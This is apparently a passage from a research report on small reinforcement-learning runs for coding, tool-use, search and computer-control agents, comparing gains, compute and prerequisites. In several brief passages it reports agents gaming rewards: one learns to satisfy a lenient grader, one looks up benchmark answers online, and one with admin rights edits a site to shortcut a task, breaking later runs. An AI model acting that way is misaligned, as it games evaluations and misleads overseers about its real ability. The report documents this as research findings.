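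Benchmark flaws matter when gains are small, because a model can gain two or three points by fitting the quirks of a benchmark with many faulty tasks. An improvement on a second benchmark is then better evidence than a tighter error bar on the first. SWE-bench Pro has flaws too. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of the tasks in its original version were broken, and they used a cleaned-up second version, as did Liu and colleagues.

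### Do the gains shrink as starting models improve?

On SWE-bench Verified, models with lower starting scores gained more. Models that started between 20% and 25% gained 15 to 19 points in the DeepSWE, SA-SWE-32B and Nebius runs, while those that started between 57% and 58% gained 3 to 5 points in *SWE-Master* and the work on SWE-Gym.

This is partly because a model at 57% has fewer failures left to fix. But the pattern also holds for the share of failures that training removed. SA-SWE-32B's training removed 20% of them, and reinforcement learning at Nebius removed 23%. The share was 13% for Qwen3.5-9B with audited tasks, 7% with the original ones, and 9% for *SWE-Master*. Faulty tests may also make some of the remaining failures impossible to fix.

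Qwen3.5-9B's smaller gain may partly reflect a smaller run, though, since its training used 10,240 rollouts, less than a sixth as many as SA-SWE-32B's. A fair comparison would apply one recipe to several starting models, and the closest to that is the pair of runs by Wu and colleagues. After 270 steps, their 14-billion-parameter model scored 31.0% and their 32-billion-parameter model 34.4%. Other groups reported scores of 18% and about 24% for the starting models, so the gains were roughly 13 and 10 points. Here too the model with the lower starting score gained more, but the difference is small and the starting scores come from different scaffolds.

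SPROUT is the main counterexample. Its starting model was the strongest of all, yet it gained 21.6 points on SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard, cutting its failures by more than half. This is one run on 51 tasks, but if the result holds up, it would mean that strong models still have room to improve when ordinary GRPO runs out of useful signal.

Gains from small runs are also likely to shrink over time, because newer open models have probably already had agentic training of this kind from their developers, which leaves less for a small run to add. Newer models can also outscore older ones that were given a small run. SA-SWE-32B scored 39.4% after 4,601 H100-hours of training. In the same scaffold, Qwen3-Coder-30B, a later open model of similar size, scored 45.0% without further training. Qwen3.5-9B, which has less than a third as many parameters, scored 57.2% before Zhang and colleagues trained it, though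 in a different scaffold. For a developer who wants a capable coding agent, the choice of starting model has mattered more than any of these runs.

### The runs in common units

The table converts GPU-hours on other chips to H100-hours using each chip's peak arithmetic rate at 16-bit precision. An A100-hour counts as about 0.32 H100-hours, a B300-hour as 2.3 and an MI355X-hour as 2.5. The conversion is rough because generating text depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, and it may understate the A100 runs in particular. At that precision, 1,000 H100-hours can provide at most about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

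Scores are for SWE-bench Verified unless the table names another test. Other groups reported the "before" scores for Wu and colleagues' two models.

| Run | Starting model | Rollouts | GPU-hours | H100-equivalent hours | Before and after | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, Together AI | Qwen3-32B | 102,400 | 9,180 (H100) | 9,180 | 23% → 42.2% | — |
| SA-SWE-32B, Cao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 64,000 | 4,601 (H100) | 4,601 | 24.4% → 39.4% | Gains of 1.2 to 2.5 points, within sampling error |
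| Tests as only reward, Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 138,240 | 18,400–24,600 (A100) | 5,800–7,800 | about 24% → 34.4% | 7.7% on SWE-bench-Live Lite after training |
| Tests as only reward, 400 steps, Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 204,800 | 9,200–12,300 (A100) | 2,900–3,900 | about 18% → 32.1% | 6.3% on SWE-bench-Live Lite after training |
| Reinforcement learning only, Golubev and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B after fine-tuning | 100,000 or more | — | — | 20.5% → 39.0% | SWE-rebench: 22.5% → 35.0% (May), 21.0% → 31.7% (June) |
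| Reinforcement learning only, Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B after imitation | — | — | — | 57.8% → 61.4% | — |
| Original tasks, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 10,240 | 168–401 (MI355X) | 420–1,000 | 57.2% → 60.2% | SWE-bench Pro: 53.8% → 53.5% |
| Audited tasks, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 10,240 | 168–401 (MI355X) | 420–1,000 | 57.2% → 62.6% | SWE-bench Pro: 53.8% → 56.2% |
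| Ordinary GRPO, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 256 per step | 30 per step (B300) | 69 per step | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard: 62.7% → 74.5% | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 49.4% → 39.3% |
| SPROUT, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 256 per step | 18 per step (B300) | 41 per step | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard: 62.7% → 84.3% | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 49.4% → 64.0% |

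## How much have small runs improved tool use, web search and computer control?

Outside coding, small runs have helped most with tool use. One run of at most about 160 GPU-hours raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on an unfamiliar test by four points, beyond the gain from imitation. The evidence for web search is weaker. Most of one strong search agent's improvement seems to have come from imitation, and another agent gained either six points or one to two, depending on which model graded its answers. In computer control, a small run raised the reward on its training tasks but barely changed the score on other tasks.

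Unlike software, other kinds of work rarely come with ready-made tests, so developers first have to build an environment for the model to act in and decide what counts as success. How well they can do this varies a lot between tool use, web search and computer control.

### Tool use

A tool-use agent receives a user's request and a list of functions, such as ones that search for flights or change a booking. It calls functions, reads what they return, and sometimes asks the user a question. In training, the functions are usually short Python programs that read and change a small database, so another program can check whether the database ends up in the right state. Many developers connect the functions to the model through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

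Xu, Wang and colleagues (*EnvFactory*, 2026) had AI agents write and test 85 such environments with 842 functions in total, in areas including travel, finance and office work. They used these to generate 2,575 conversations, 1,622 for imitation and 953 for reinforcement learning. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the conversations.

Grading is harder than it looks, because two correct attempts may call functions in a different order, and a request for information leaves the database unchanged. The reward therefore combines two checks:

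R = α × R_traj + (1 − α) × R_state − γ × P_length

R_traj measures how well the function calls match a reference solution, R_state checks the final database, and P_length penalizes needlessly long attempts. Weighting the two checks equally (α = 0.5) worked best, and using only one lowered the score.

The table shows three tests that the models did not train on. The multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) has 800 tasks. τ²-Bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with another model playing the customer. VitaBench covers everyday services such as food delivery and travel booking.

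| Model | Test | Starting model | Reinforcement learning alone | Imitation alone | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | BFCL multi-turn | 16.8% | 18.3% | 23.3% | 28.4% |
| | τ²-Bench | 14.6% | 18.3% | 15.6% | 15.1% |
| | VitaBench | 1.3% | 1.7% | 6.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL multi-turn | 33.5% | 41.4% | 44.3% | 48.5% |
| | τ²-Bench | 25.3% | 24.8% | 25.3% | 30.1% |
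| | VitaBench | 7.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | BFCL multi-turn | 41.3% | 44.4% | 46.5% | 49.0% |
| | τ²-Bench | 32.3% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 33.7% |
| | VitaBench | 16.7% | 17.0% | 16.7% | 18.7% |

The 4-billion-parameter model gained 15 points on BFCL, but only 4.3 of them came from reinforcement learning. The difference between two BFCL scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the 4.3-point gain could be luck. With reinforcement learning alone, the same model gained 7.9 points, which is much less likely to be luck. After imitation, reinforcement learning raised eight of the nine scores in the table, mostly by one to five points. On MCP-Atlas, a test with real tool servers, it raised the number of tasks the 8-billion-parameter model solved from 24 to 40 out of 291.

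Xu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for the 4-billion-parameter model took about 20 GPU-hours on eight chips, but that figure may be too low. They also report 20 GPU-hours for generating 1,000 example conversations on two chips, but elsewhere say this takes 20 hours, which would be 40 GPU-hours. If they also reported elapsed hours as GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning, it took about 160 GPU-hours.

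The higher figure, 160 GPU-hours, is more likely given the number of rollouts. Each user request in a conversation was a separate training sample, for a total of about 4,600. With ten passes and 8 rollouts per sample, the model made an estimated 370,000 short rollouts. In 20 GPU-hours, each rollout would get a fifth of a second of GPU time. An H100 at 10% of its peak could process only about 600 tokens in that time, which is hardly enough for a request that takes several tool calls. But even 160 GPU-hours is less than 4% of what SA-SWE-32B took, though that model is about eight times larger.

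### Tool use without imitation

A second group, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026), trained three models without imitation in *ToolVerse*. They built 422 environments with about 4,400 functions and used 32 A100 chips. Every score rose on three outside tests, including ACEBench-Agent, another test of multi-step tool use. Each cell below gives a model's score before training, after ordinary GRPO, and after the group's own variant of GRPO. Each score is the average of four evaluations.

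| Model | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-Bench | ACEBench-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25.4% → 28.5% → 28.3% | 21.1% → 25.8% → 26.8% | 41.3% → 48.3% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9% → 35.3% → 37.5% | 27.9% → 30.1% → 32.4% | 46.5% → 56.7% → 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.9% → 22.5% → 24.1% | 24.4% → 30.2% → 32.4% | 47.8% → 50.8% → 61.7% |

Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a correct first step gets the blame for a mistake ten steps later. The variant scores each turn separately, by checking whether the model made the function calls in a reference solution. The advantage of a turn is then

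A_total = A_local + λ × A_future

where A_local compares the rollout's score on this turn with the other rollouts' scores on the same turn, A_future does the same for the turns that follow, and λ is 0.5. If the current turn is wrong, its later successes count as zero, so the model gets no credit for a lucky recovery.

This last rule seems to matter, because without it Qwen3-8B scored 28.2% on τ²-Bench, compared with 32.4% for the full method and 30.1% for ordinary GRPO. With A_local alone, it scored 27.3%, slightly below the starting model.

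The gains are meaningful only within each group's own set-up. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues trained scored 37.5% after training, but the same model scored 41.3% before training in the tests by Xu and colleagues. Comparing one group's score before training with the other's score after training would show a gain of 20 points or a loss of 4, depending on which group's "before" score was used.

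### How much variety does a small run need?

*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) built 1,978 environments with 19,822 functions and trained Qwen3 models on growing subsets of the environments. The average score on four tests rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them, and most of the increase came between 10 and 500 environments.

That curve overstates what reinforcement learning did. The 18.4% is the average score of the original Qwen3-8B, while the final model had also been trained to imitate a stronger model's transcripts, drawn from a set of 40,000. Half of the 20-point increase comes from a single test of answering questions by searching the web, where the score rose from 7% to 47%.

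A separate experiment in the same paper better isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues took EnvScaler-8B, a tool-use model that several of them had helped build, and looked for environments in which it did badly. They generated new tasks in those environments and continued its reinforcement learning. After two rounds, it had gained 3.7 points on τ²-Bench, 2.4 on BFCL and 5.6 on a set of database tasks. These gains are about the size of those in *EnvFactory*. The second round added less than the first on every test.

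The main run used 5,000 tasks, with 32 tasks per step and 8 rollouts per task, so one pass takes about 156 steps and 40,000 rollouts. If every rollout reached the limit of 80K tokens, the recipe count would be

40,000 × 80,000 × 8 × 10^9 × 8 ≈ 2 × 10^20 FLOP

or somewhat over a third of SA-SWE-32B's. At SA-SWE-32B's ratio of counted arithmetic to chip time, that would take about 1,700 H100-hours. This is a rough estimate for one pass, and it leaves out the imitation stage.

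Adding environments usually adds tasks too, so it is hard to tell which of the two helps. Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple separated them in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (October 2026). They generated 458,752 tasks in 64 simulated apps and trained 849 models of four sizes on different selections. They could vary the number of apps (A), the number of tasks per app (T), the number of starting databases per task (S), and the amount of irrelevant data in each database (D).

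With 64 to 512 tasks, models did best when all the tasks came from just eight apps. From 4,096 tasks upward, spreading them over all 64 apps was clearly better. Starting databases followed the same pattern: one per task was best up to about 512 training examples, and four per task beyond 4,096. The fitted law for a model of a given size is

score = σ(c₀ + c_A × log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T × log₂ T)^ν

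where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c₀, c_A, b₀, b_T and ν are constants fitted to the data. A score of 0 is the starting model's performance and 1 is the best that any model reached. The first factor is a ceiling that depends on variety, and the second describes how close the model gets to it as tasks are added. On the largest runs, which Szot and colleagues had kept out of the fit, the law was off by 0.03 on average. A law based only on the number of tasks was off by 0.17.

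The choice of training tasks mattered less than whether the model was trained at all. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 14.7% on the harder part of AppWorld, a test of tasks across everyday phone apps. Training on a varied selection of 32,768 tasks raised its score to 45.0%, while a narrower selection of the same size, with less irrelevant data, raised it to 38.4%. The 27-billion-parameter model scored almost the same with the two selections, at 74.1% and 73.8% respectively.

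All 849 models learned by imitating successful transcripts from GLM-5.2, a stronger open model, because a reinforcement-learning run for every selection would have cost too much. The law may therefore not hold for reinforcement learning. If it does, a few hundred tasks in a handful of environments would be a sensible design for a small run.

Large-scale imitation also beat the small runs on their own test. A Qwen3-4B that imitated the full data set for four passes scored 50.5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, compared with 48.5% for *EnvFactory*, and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 55.6%, compared with 49.0%. But the smaller model's four passes over 5.9 billion tokens took an estimated 5.7 × 10^20 FLOP by the recipe count. The reinforcement learning in *EnvFactory* can't have used more than that even if it ran for 160 H100-hours at perfect utilization, and it probably used far less.

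### A run on 64 tasks

In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters*, the Agents-A1 Team (2026) used the smallest training set but a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token. The team first trained a general agent by imitation. It then trained separate specialist models, including one for tool use and one for web search, and finally trained the general agent to match the specialists' predictions on the general agent's own attempts.

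The tool-use specialist learned first by imitation, then through a few steps of reinforcement learning on only 64 hard tasks that the model had come close to solving but failed. Training reused each task many times. For example, in 20 steps with 32 tasks per step and 8 attempts per task, the model would attempt each of the 64 tasks 80 times. To help the model learn more from its failures, the reward gave partial credit only to failed attempts, so a failure that met most of the requirements ranked above one that met few.

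The specialist scored 82.5% on τ²-Bench. That is 50 points above the 32.5% the Agents-A1 Team measured for the starting model, but only 1.3 points above the 81.2% reported by that model's own developers. The team suspects that the two starting scores differ because of differences between versions of the benchmark.

There is no such dispute about VitaBench, where the score rose from 26.0% to 44.2%. The team doesn't say how much of this gain came before the reinforcement learning. The general agent reached 37.3% by imitation alone, which suggests that training on the 64 tasks added a few points at most, though the general agent imitated a different set of transcripts. The run on 64 tasks may well have worked, but we can't tell from these scores.

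### Web search and research

A search agent answers a question by sending queries to a search engine, opening pages and combining what it finds. The answer is usually a name, a number or a short phrase, but the wording varies too much for a simple program to compare it with the correct answer, so another language model grades it.

To train its search specialist, the Agents-A1 Team selected about 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly in some but not all of five attempts. The reward combined a judge's verdict with small penalties for repeating queries and for searching too long. Each step used 32 questions with 8 rollouts per question, and each rollout allowed up to 300 tool calls and 131K tokens. One pass through the questions takes about 16,000 rollouts, or at most about 5 × 10^19 FLOP by the recipe count. At SA-SWE-32B's ratio of FLOP to H100-hours, that is an estimated 400 H100-hours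 or so, excluding the imitation stage.

The table compares this specialist with the general agent, which at that point had been trained only to imitate transcripts. GAIA contains questions for a general assistant, SEAL-0 and XBench-DeepResearch test search, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level academic questions.

| Test | Starting model | General agent, imitation only | Search specialist, imitation and reinforcement learning |
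|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 59.8% | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| SEAL-0 | 41.4% | 52.3% | 54.1% |
| XBench-DeepResearch | 77.0% | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 47.4% | 41.6% | 50.3% |

(The paper's text gives the specialist's GAIA score as 85.4%, which would put it well below the general agent.) On the first three tests, imitation accounts for nearly all the improvement. Humanity's Last Exam is an exception, but the specialist's higher score there may reflect its training transcripts, which were all from search, rather than the reinforcement learning. The general agent had also learned from coding and science transcripts, and the team thinks mixing such different styles of reasoning hurt it on that test.

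Cao and colleagues, who trained SA-SWE-32B, also trained a small research agent from Qwen3-8B, this time without an imitation stage. It learned from science questions, with 64 questions and 8 rollouts for each per step, for at least 33 steps. That makes 17,000 rollouts or more. They tested it on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and had two different models grade the answers:

| Grader | Before | After | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
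|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model that also gave the reward in training | 12.6% | 18.8% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, a stricter judge | 9.2% | 10.2% or 11.0% | 1.0 or 1.8 | 1.9 |

The agent got 50% more questions right according to the first grader, but may not have improved at all according to the second. This is probably because the first grader is lenient and the agent trained on its verdicts, so it learned to write answers that this grader accepts. Some of the extra answers may be correct ones that the stricter second grader rejected, but a gain that nearly disappears under a different grader is weak evidence that the agent got better at research.

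Cao and colleagues also had to block sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, because the agent sometimes found benchmark answers on public pages instead of working them out. The tools needed a lot of computing too, which a count of GPU-hours for the trained model alone would leave out. A second, much larger model summarized each web page before the 8-billion-parameter agent read it. In one set-up, running a 32-billion-parameter summarizer on a single H200 chip stretched each training step to 35 minutes, compared with 10 when an outside service did the summarizing. When the summarizer couldn't keep up, requests timed out and spoiled the rollouts, and training took several steps to recover.

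### Machine-learning engineering

MLE-Bench-Lite tests how well an agent can train other models. The agent gets a data set from one of 22 past competitions on the website Kaggle and has to build a model that would have won a medal. The Agents-A1 Team raised its 35-billion-parameter model's medal rate from 24.2% to 39.4% by imitation, and to 43.9% in the final stage of training. Much larger models without this training still did better, with Kimi-K2.6 reaching 62.1% and GPT-5.5 reaching 72.7%.

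The rise from 39.4% to 43.9% in the last step is three more medals in 66 attempts, which could easily be chance. It also came from matching specialist models. The team used reinforcement learning for search, tool use and instruction following, but doesn't describe using it for engineering.

The compute needed for each attempt may explain why. An attempt can take up to 12 hours on an H200 chip while the agent trains models. The evaluation, with three attempts at each of 22 competitions, could use 792 GPU-hours, several times as many as the whole reinforcement-learning run in *EnvFactory*. A single training step with 512 such attempts, the number in SA-SWE-32B's run, could use over 6,000 GPU-hours. A small run in this area is possible only if the tasks are much shorter.

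### Computer control

In computer control, the agent clicks, types and scrolls as a person would. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in OSWorld, a benchmark that runs tasks on a virtual desktop and checks the result with a program. The model read a text description of the windows and buttons instead of seeing the screen, and wrote short Python commands to move the mouse or press keys.

Training data was scarce, so the researchers took 32 tasks from the benchmark itself, choosing ones the model sometimes solved. Each step used 8 tasks with 8 rollouts each. The training reward rose steadily, but accuracy on the validation tasks improved little or not at all. The researchers conclude that the tasks are too hard for a model of this size, and note that the same pattern had appeared in ARPO, an earlier project with a similar set-up.

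The small number of tasks is an equally good explanation. There were only 32, and each step used 8 of them, so the model saw each task every four steps and could raise its reward by learning where the right buttons were. Zhou and colleagues trained the same starting model in 422 environments, and it improved on unfamiliar tool-use tests. But their run also used a different kind of task, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

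Results on controlling a web browser are mixed. SA-SWE-32B's small gain on websites was within sampling error. Dong and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter model improved clearly on one set of browser tasks after imitation and training in nearly 2,000 environments. It scored 4.0% both before and after on the browser tasks in another benchmark, MCP-Mark, but its score on that benchmark's database tasks rose from 4.8% to 19.1%.

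### Which tasks respond to small runs

The table below lists the reinforcement-learning runs and their approximate sizes. The estimates in H100-hours assume that each run makes one pass through the tasks and that every rollout reaches its token limit. The 370,000 rollouts in the first row cover ten passes.

| Run | Model | Training tasks | Rollouts | Compute | What reinforcement learning changed |
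|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 953 conversations | 370,000 short ones (estimate) | 20–160 GPU-hours | BFCL multi-turn: 44.3% → 48.5% |
| Tool use with ordinary GRPO, Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | at most 4,220 | — | — | BFCL multi-turn: 28.9% → 35.3% |
| Tool use, Dong and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 5,000 | 40,000 (estimate) | 1,700 H100-hours (estimate) | Not separated from imitation |
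| Tool use, Agents-A1 Team | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 64 | — | — | Not separated from imitation |
| Web search, Agents-A1 Team | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | about 2,000 | 16,000 (estimate) | 400 H100-hours (estimate) | Not separated from imitation |
| Research, Cao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | — | 17,000 or more | — | Humanity's Last Exam: up 6.2 points or 1 to 2, depending on the grader |
| Desktop control, Cao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 32 | 64 per step | — | Little or no gain on validation tasks |

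Tool use has two practical advantages over web search and computer control. A program can check the function calls and the final database, so training doesn't need a judge that might be too lenient. Attempts also take less time and computing resources. A Python function that looks up a booking returns almost immediately, while a search agent has to wait for web pages and summaries, and a desktop agent needs a virtual machine for every rollout.

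Small runs need more than a reliable check. OSWorld has one, but the desktop run lacked a large supply of tasks that the model could sometimes solve. AI agents can now write hundreds of tool-use environments, but building them for realistic desktop software is much harder. If that becomes easier, small runs may start to work for computer control as well.

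## What must already exist before a small run works?

A small run improves an agent only if the starting model already succeeds at some of the training tasks, the scores are mostly right, and the settings are close to ones that work. Published GPU-hours rarely include the compute used to meet these conditions. For example, the 168 to 401 GPU-hours that Zhang and colleagues report for their 9-billion-parameter coding agent cover training only. To choose the training tasks, they first had the model attempt at least 1,413 tasks eight times each. That is at least 11,304 attempts, more than the 10,240 in a training run.

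A developer who can download a suitable model, tasks and settings avoids most of this work. Repeating a known result can therefore take much less compute than discovering it did.

### A starting model that sometimes succeeds

GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all get the same score. If the model solves a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

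1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

where p⁸ is the chance that all eight succeed and (1 − p)⁸ the chance that all eight fail.

| Success rate on the task | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | almost never | 0.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | almost never | 7.7% |
| 10% | 43.0% | almost never | 57.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 90% | almost never | 43.0% | 57.0% |

At a success rate of 1%, twelve of every thirteen groups teach the model nothing.

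An average success rate can hide this problem. The 9-billion-parameter model solved its original training tasks 48.3% of the time before training. If it had solved every task at that rate, 99% of the groups would have been mixed. Only 61.6% were, because the model nearly always failed some tasks and nearly always solved others. Even that share depended on Zhang and colleagues limiting never-solved tasks to 15% of the training set, compared with 54% of the pool they drew from.

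Larger groups are more likely to mix successes and failures, but at a success rate of 1%, the model still needs about 100 rollouts per success, whatever the group size. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used 64 rollouts per task for its coding agent. At that success rate, a group of 64 is mixed 47% of the time, while the same 64 rollouts split into eight groups of eight would produce 0.62 mixed groups on average.

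GRPO can't begin to improve a model whose success rate is too close to zero. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) shows this with a toy task where an agent must press colored buttons in a secret order. When the order was green, blue, red, the untrained model already succeeded in 60% of attempts, and GRPO raised that to 100% within eight updates. When the order was red, red, green, even groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the score stayed at zero. The second task was no more complex than the first, but the model didn't happen to try that sequence.

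Other kinds of training can sometimes produce the first successes. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned from reviewing its own failed attempts. On two software tasks that it had failed 64 times out of 64, its success rate rose to 1.75% and 3.29% after 40 updates. At those rates, 13% and 23% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures, enough for GRPO to begin. But each run trained on a single task, so the results don't show that the model got better at software in general.

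### Earlier agentic training

Most developers raise the model's success rate before reinforcement learning begins. They may add agent transcripts and software data to pretraining, or to a *midtraining* stage after it. They may also give the model a *cold start*, which is supervised training on example transcripts.

Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a direct test of whether agentic data in pretraining helps later reinforcement learning. Yandex compared models pretrained with and without this data, giving both the same cold start before reinforcement learning. The model that had seen agentic data trained more stably and reached a higher level. Yandex gives no scores for this comparison, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

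Yandex does give scores from before reinforcement learning. It compared the model before and after a final pretraining stage devoted to reasoning and agentic interaction, again with the same cold start. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.0% to 54.2%, a larger gain than any reinforcement-learning run described earlier achieved on that benchmark. The score on VitaBench rose from 15.7% to 23.6%, and on BFCL only from 67.8% to 69.2%. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from agent transcripts and how much from hard mathematics and programming problems.

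In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) separated the effect of agent transcripts from that of other midtraining data. They midtrained a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, once with transcripts as about a tenth of the data and once without any. After identical supervised training, the model midtrained with transcripts scored 63.5% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 60.5% for the one midtrained without them and 59.7% for a model with no midtraining. Most of the gain therefore came from the transcripts.

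The table compares the compute used in such stages with that used in SA-SWE-32B's reinforcement learning. The estimates for the earlier stages use 6 FLOP per token for each parameter the model uses on that token, while the estimate for SA-SWE-32B uses the recipe count of 8.

| Stage | Tokens | Parameters in use | Estimated FLOP | Relative to SA-SWE-32B's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, Yandex | 17.5 trillion | 3 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 570 times |
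| Midtraining, Nemotron 3.5 Super | 280 billion | 12 billion | 2.0 × 10^22 | 37 times |
| Midtraining, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 500 billion | 3 billion | 9.0 × 10^21 | 16 times |
| Reinforcement learning, SA-SWE-32B | at most 2.1 billion | 33 billion | 5.5 × 10^20 | 1 |

Midtraining for tool use can be smaller. In *MidTool*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 20.3 billion tokens, or about 1 × 10^21 FLOP for their 8-billion-parameter model. This midtraining improved results on three tool-use benchmarks, both after supervised training and after reinforcement learning. The stage was deliberately small, but its compute was still nearly twice the recipe count for SA-SWE-32B's run.

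A separate midtraining stage isn't strictly necessary. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that midtraining changed little in NVIDIA's usual test scaffold, where the model already scored well, and the released Lightning model skipped the stage. SA-SWE-32B and DeepSWE also had no cold start, but their base model, Qwen3-32B, could already solve about 24% of SWE-bench Verified. GRPO needs a model that already has a reasonable success rate, regardless of which training stage provided it.

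A cold start can even make reinforcement learning less effective. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), ordinary GRPO did better without one, although a variant that scores individual steps did better with one. The paper suggests that imitation makes the model explore less, so GRPO reinforces repeated tool calls. Singhal and colleagues also warn that very long supervised training can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. That fits the results for Together AI's four imitation-trained models, none of which improved.

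### Dividing compute between imitation and reinforcement learning

In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) measured how best to split a fixed compute budget between imitation and reinforcement learning for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that controls a web browser. A 70-billion-parameter teacher first produced successful transcripts for the smaller model to imitate. At various points during imitation, they switched a copy of the smaller model to reinforcement learning with GRPO. Their compute totals include the teacher's work on every transcript, including the failed ones they discarded.

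The experiments used two benchmarks, MiniWoB++, which has simple tasks on a single page, such as picking a date, and WorkArena, which has office tasks in business software. "New goals" are new versions of the training tasks, and "new tasks" are ones the model never trained on.

| Training | MiniWoB++, new goals | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, new goals | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
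| None | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Imitation alone | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| The teacher | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |

Imitation followed by reinforcement learning did best throughout, and switching early in imitation, but not at the very start, worked best. On MiniWoB++, the combined training matched the best result of pure imitation with about 6 × 10^18 FLOP instead of 11 × 10^18. That is roughly a ninetieth of the compute counted for SA-SWE-32B's recipe, and at 10% utilization it would take about 17 H100-hours, including the teacher model's share. The run is very small and the gain is large, but most MiniWoB++ tasks take only two to five steps.

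On WorkArena, reinforcement learning alone did not change the model's score on new goals. Even after imitation, the model never solved 14 of the 33 tasks. Vattikonda and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's limits and a lack of rewards, since a model that fails every attempt at a task has no successes to learn from.

The reported scores are also somewhat higher than a developer should expect from running the recipe once. For the compute comparison, Vattikonda and colleagues averaged the best two of ten reinforcement-learning runs, because they were comparing them with an imitation run that was also among the best.

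For simpler tool calling, reinforcement learning may not be worth adding. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) compared imitation and reinforcement learning on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On tasks like those in training, imitation alone was best in 15 of 18 comparisons. On other data sets, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, was best in 29 of 54, but its average lead over imitation was under one point.

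### Tasks, scores and helper models

Someone has to build the tasks and check that they are scored correctly. In the SWE-Gym audit, 74% of the never-solved tasks in the original training set had a test that rejects correct fixes. The audit used AI models and cost at least $1.30 per task, or at least $2,600 for about 2,000 tasks. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour for Nvidia's H800 chip. At those prices, a run of 168 to 401 GPU-hours would cost about $250 to $1,200. Zhang and colleagues trained on AMD's newer MI355X, which may cost more, but the audit probably still cost more than any one of their runs.

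Testing also takes compute. Zhang and colleagues tested the eight checkpoints from each of these runs with 400 attempts per checkpoint to choose the best. The final tests took another 2,864 attempts, bringing the total to about 6,100 per run, or 60% as many as in training.

An environment may also need repairs after training starts. Vattikonda and colleagues gave their agents administrator rights in WorkArena. One agent edited its homepage to add a direct link to an order form instead of finding the form through the catalogue. This counted as a success, but the change stayed in place and caused later agents to fail.

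Larger models often do part of the work, and their compute appears in no GPU-hour total for the trained model:

- *Teachers* write the transcripts for a cold start. In *DIVE* (2026), a strong model attempts each task, and the developers discard those it fails. The trained model then attempts the tasks several times, so that the developers can keep the ones it sometimes solves.
- *Data writers* produce training text. Jiang and colleagues used three versions of GPT-5 and an open model with 235 billion parameters to write data for models of 4 and 8 billion.
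- *Judges* score attempts during the run. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a judge model gives 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise.

When a developer uses an outside model, the computing happens in someone else's data center, so the developer sees only a bill and its chip logs won't record the computing.

### Settings that work

A run with a good model and good tasks can still fail if the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is too high. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter web agent that solved 27 of 55 test episodes after imitation training. None of the reinforcement-learning set-ups clearly improved on this, and the best two solved about two more episodes. A medium learning rate lowered the success rate by 15 points, and the highest reduced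 it to zero.

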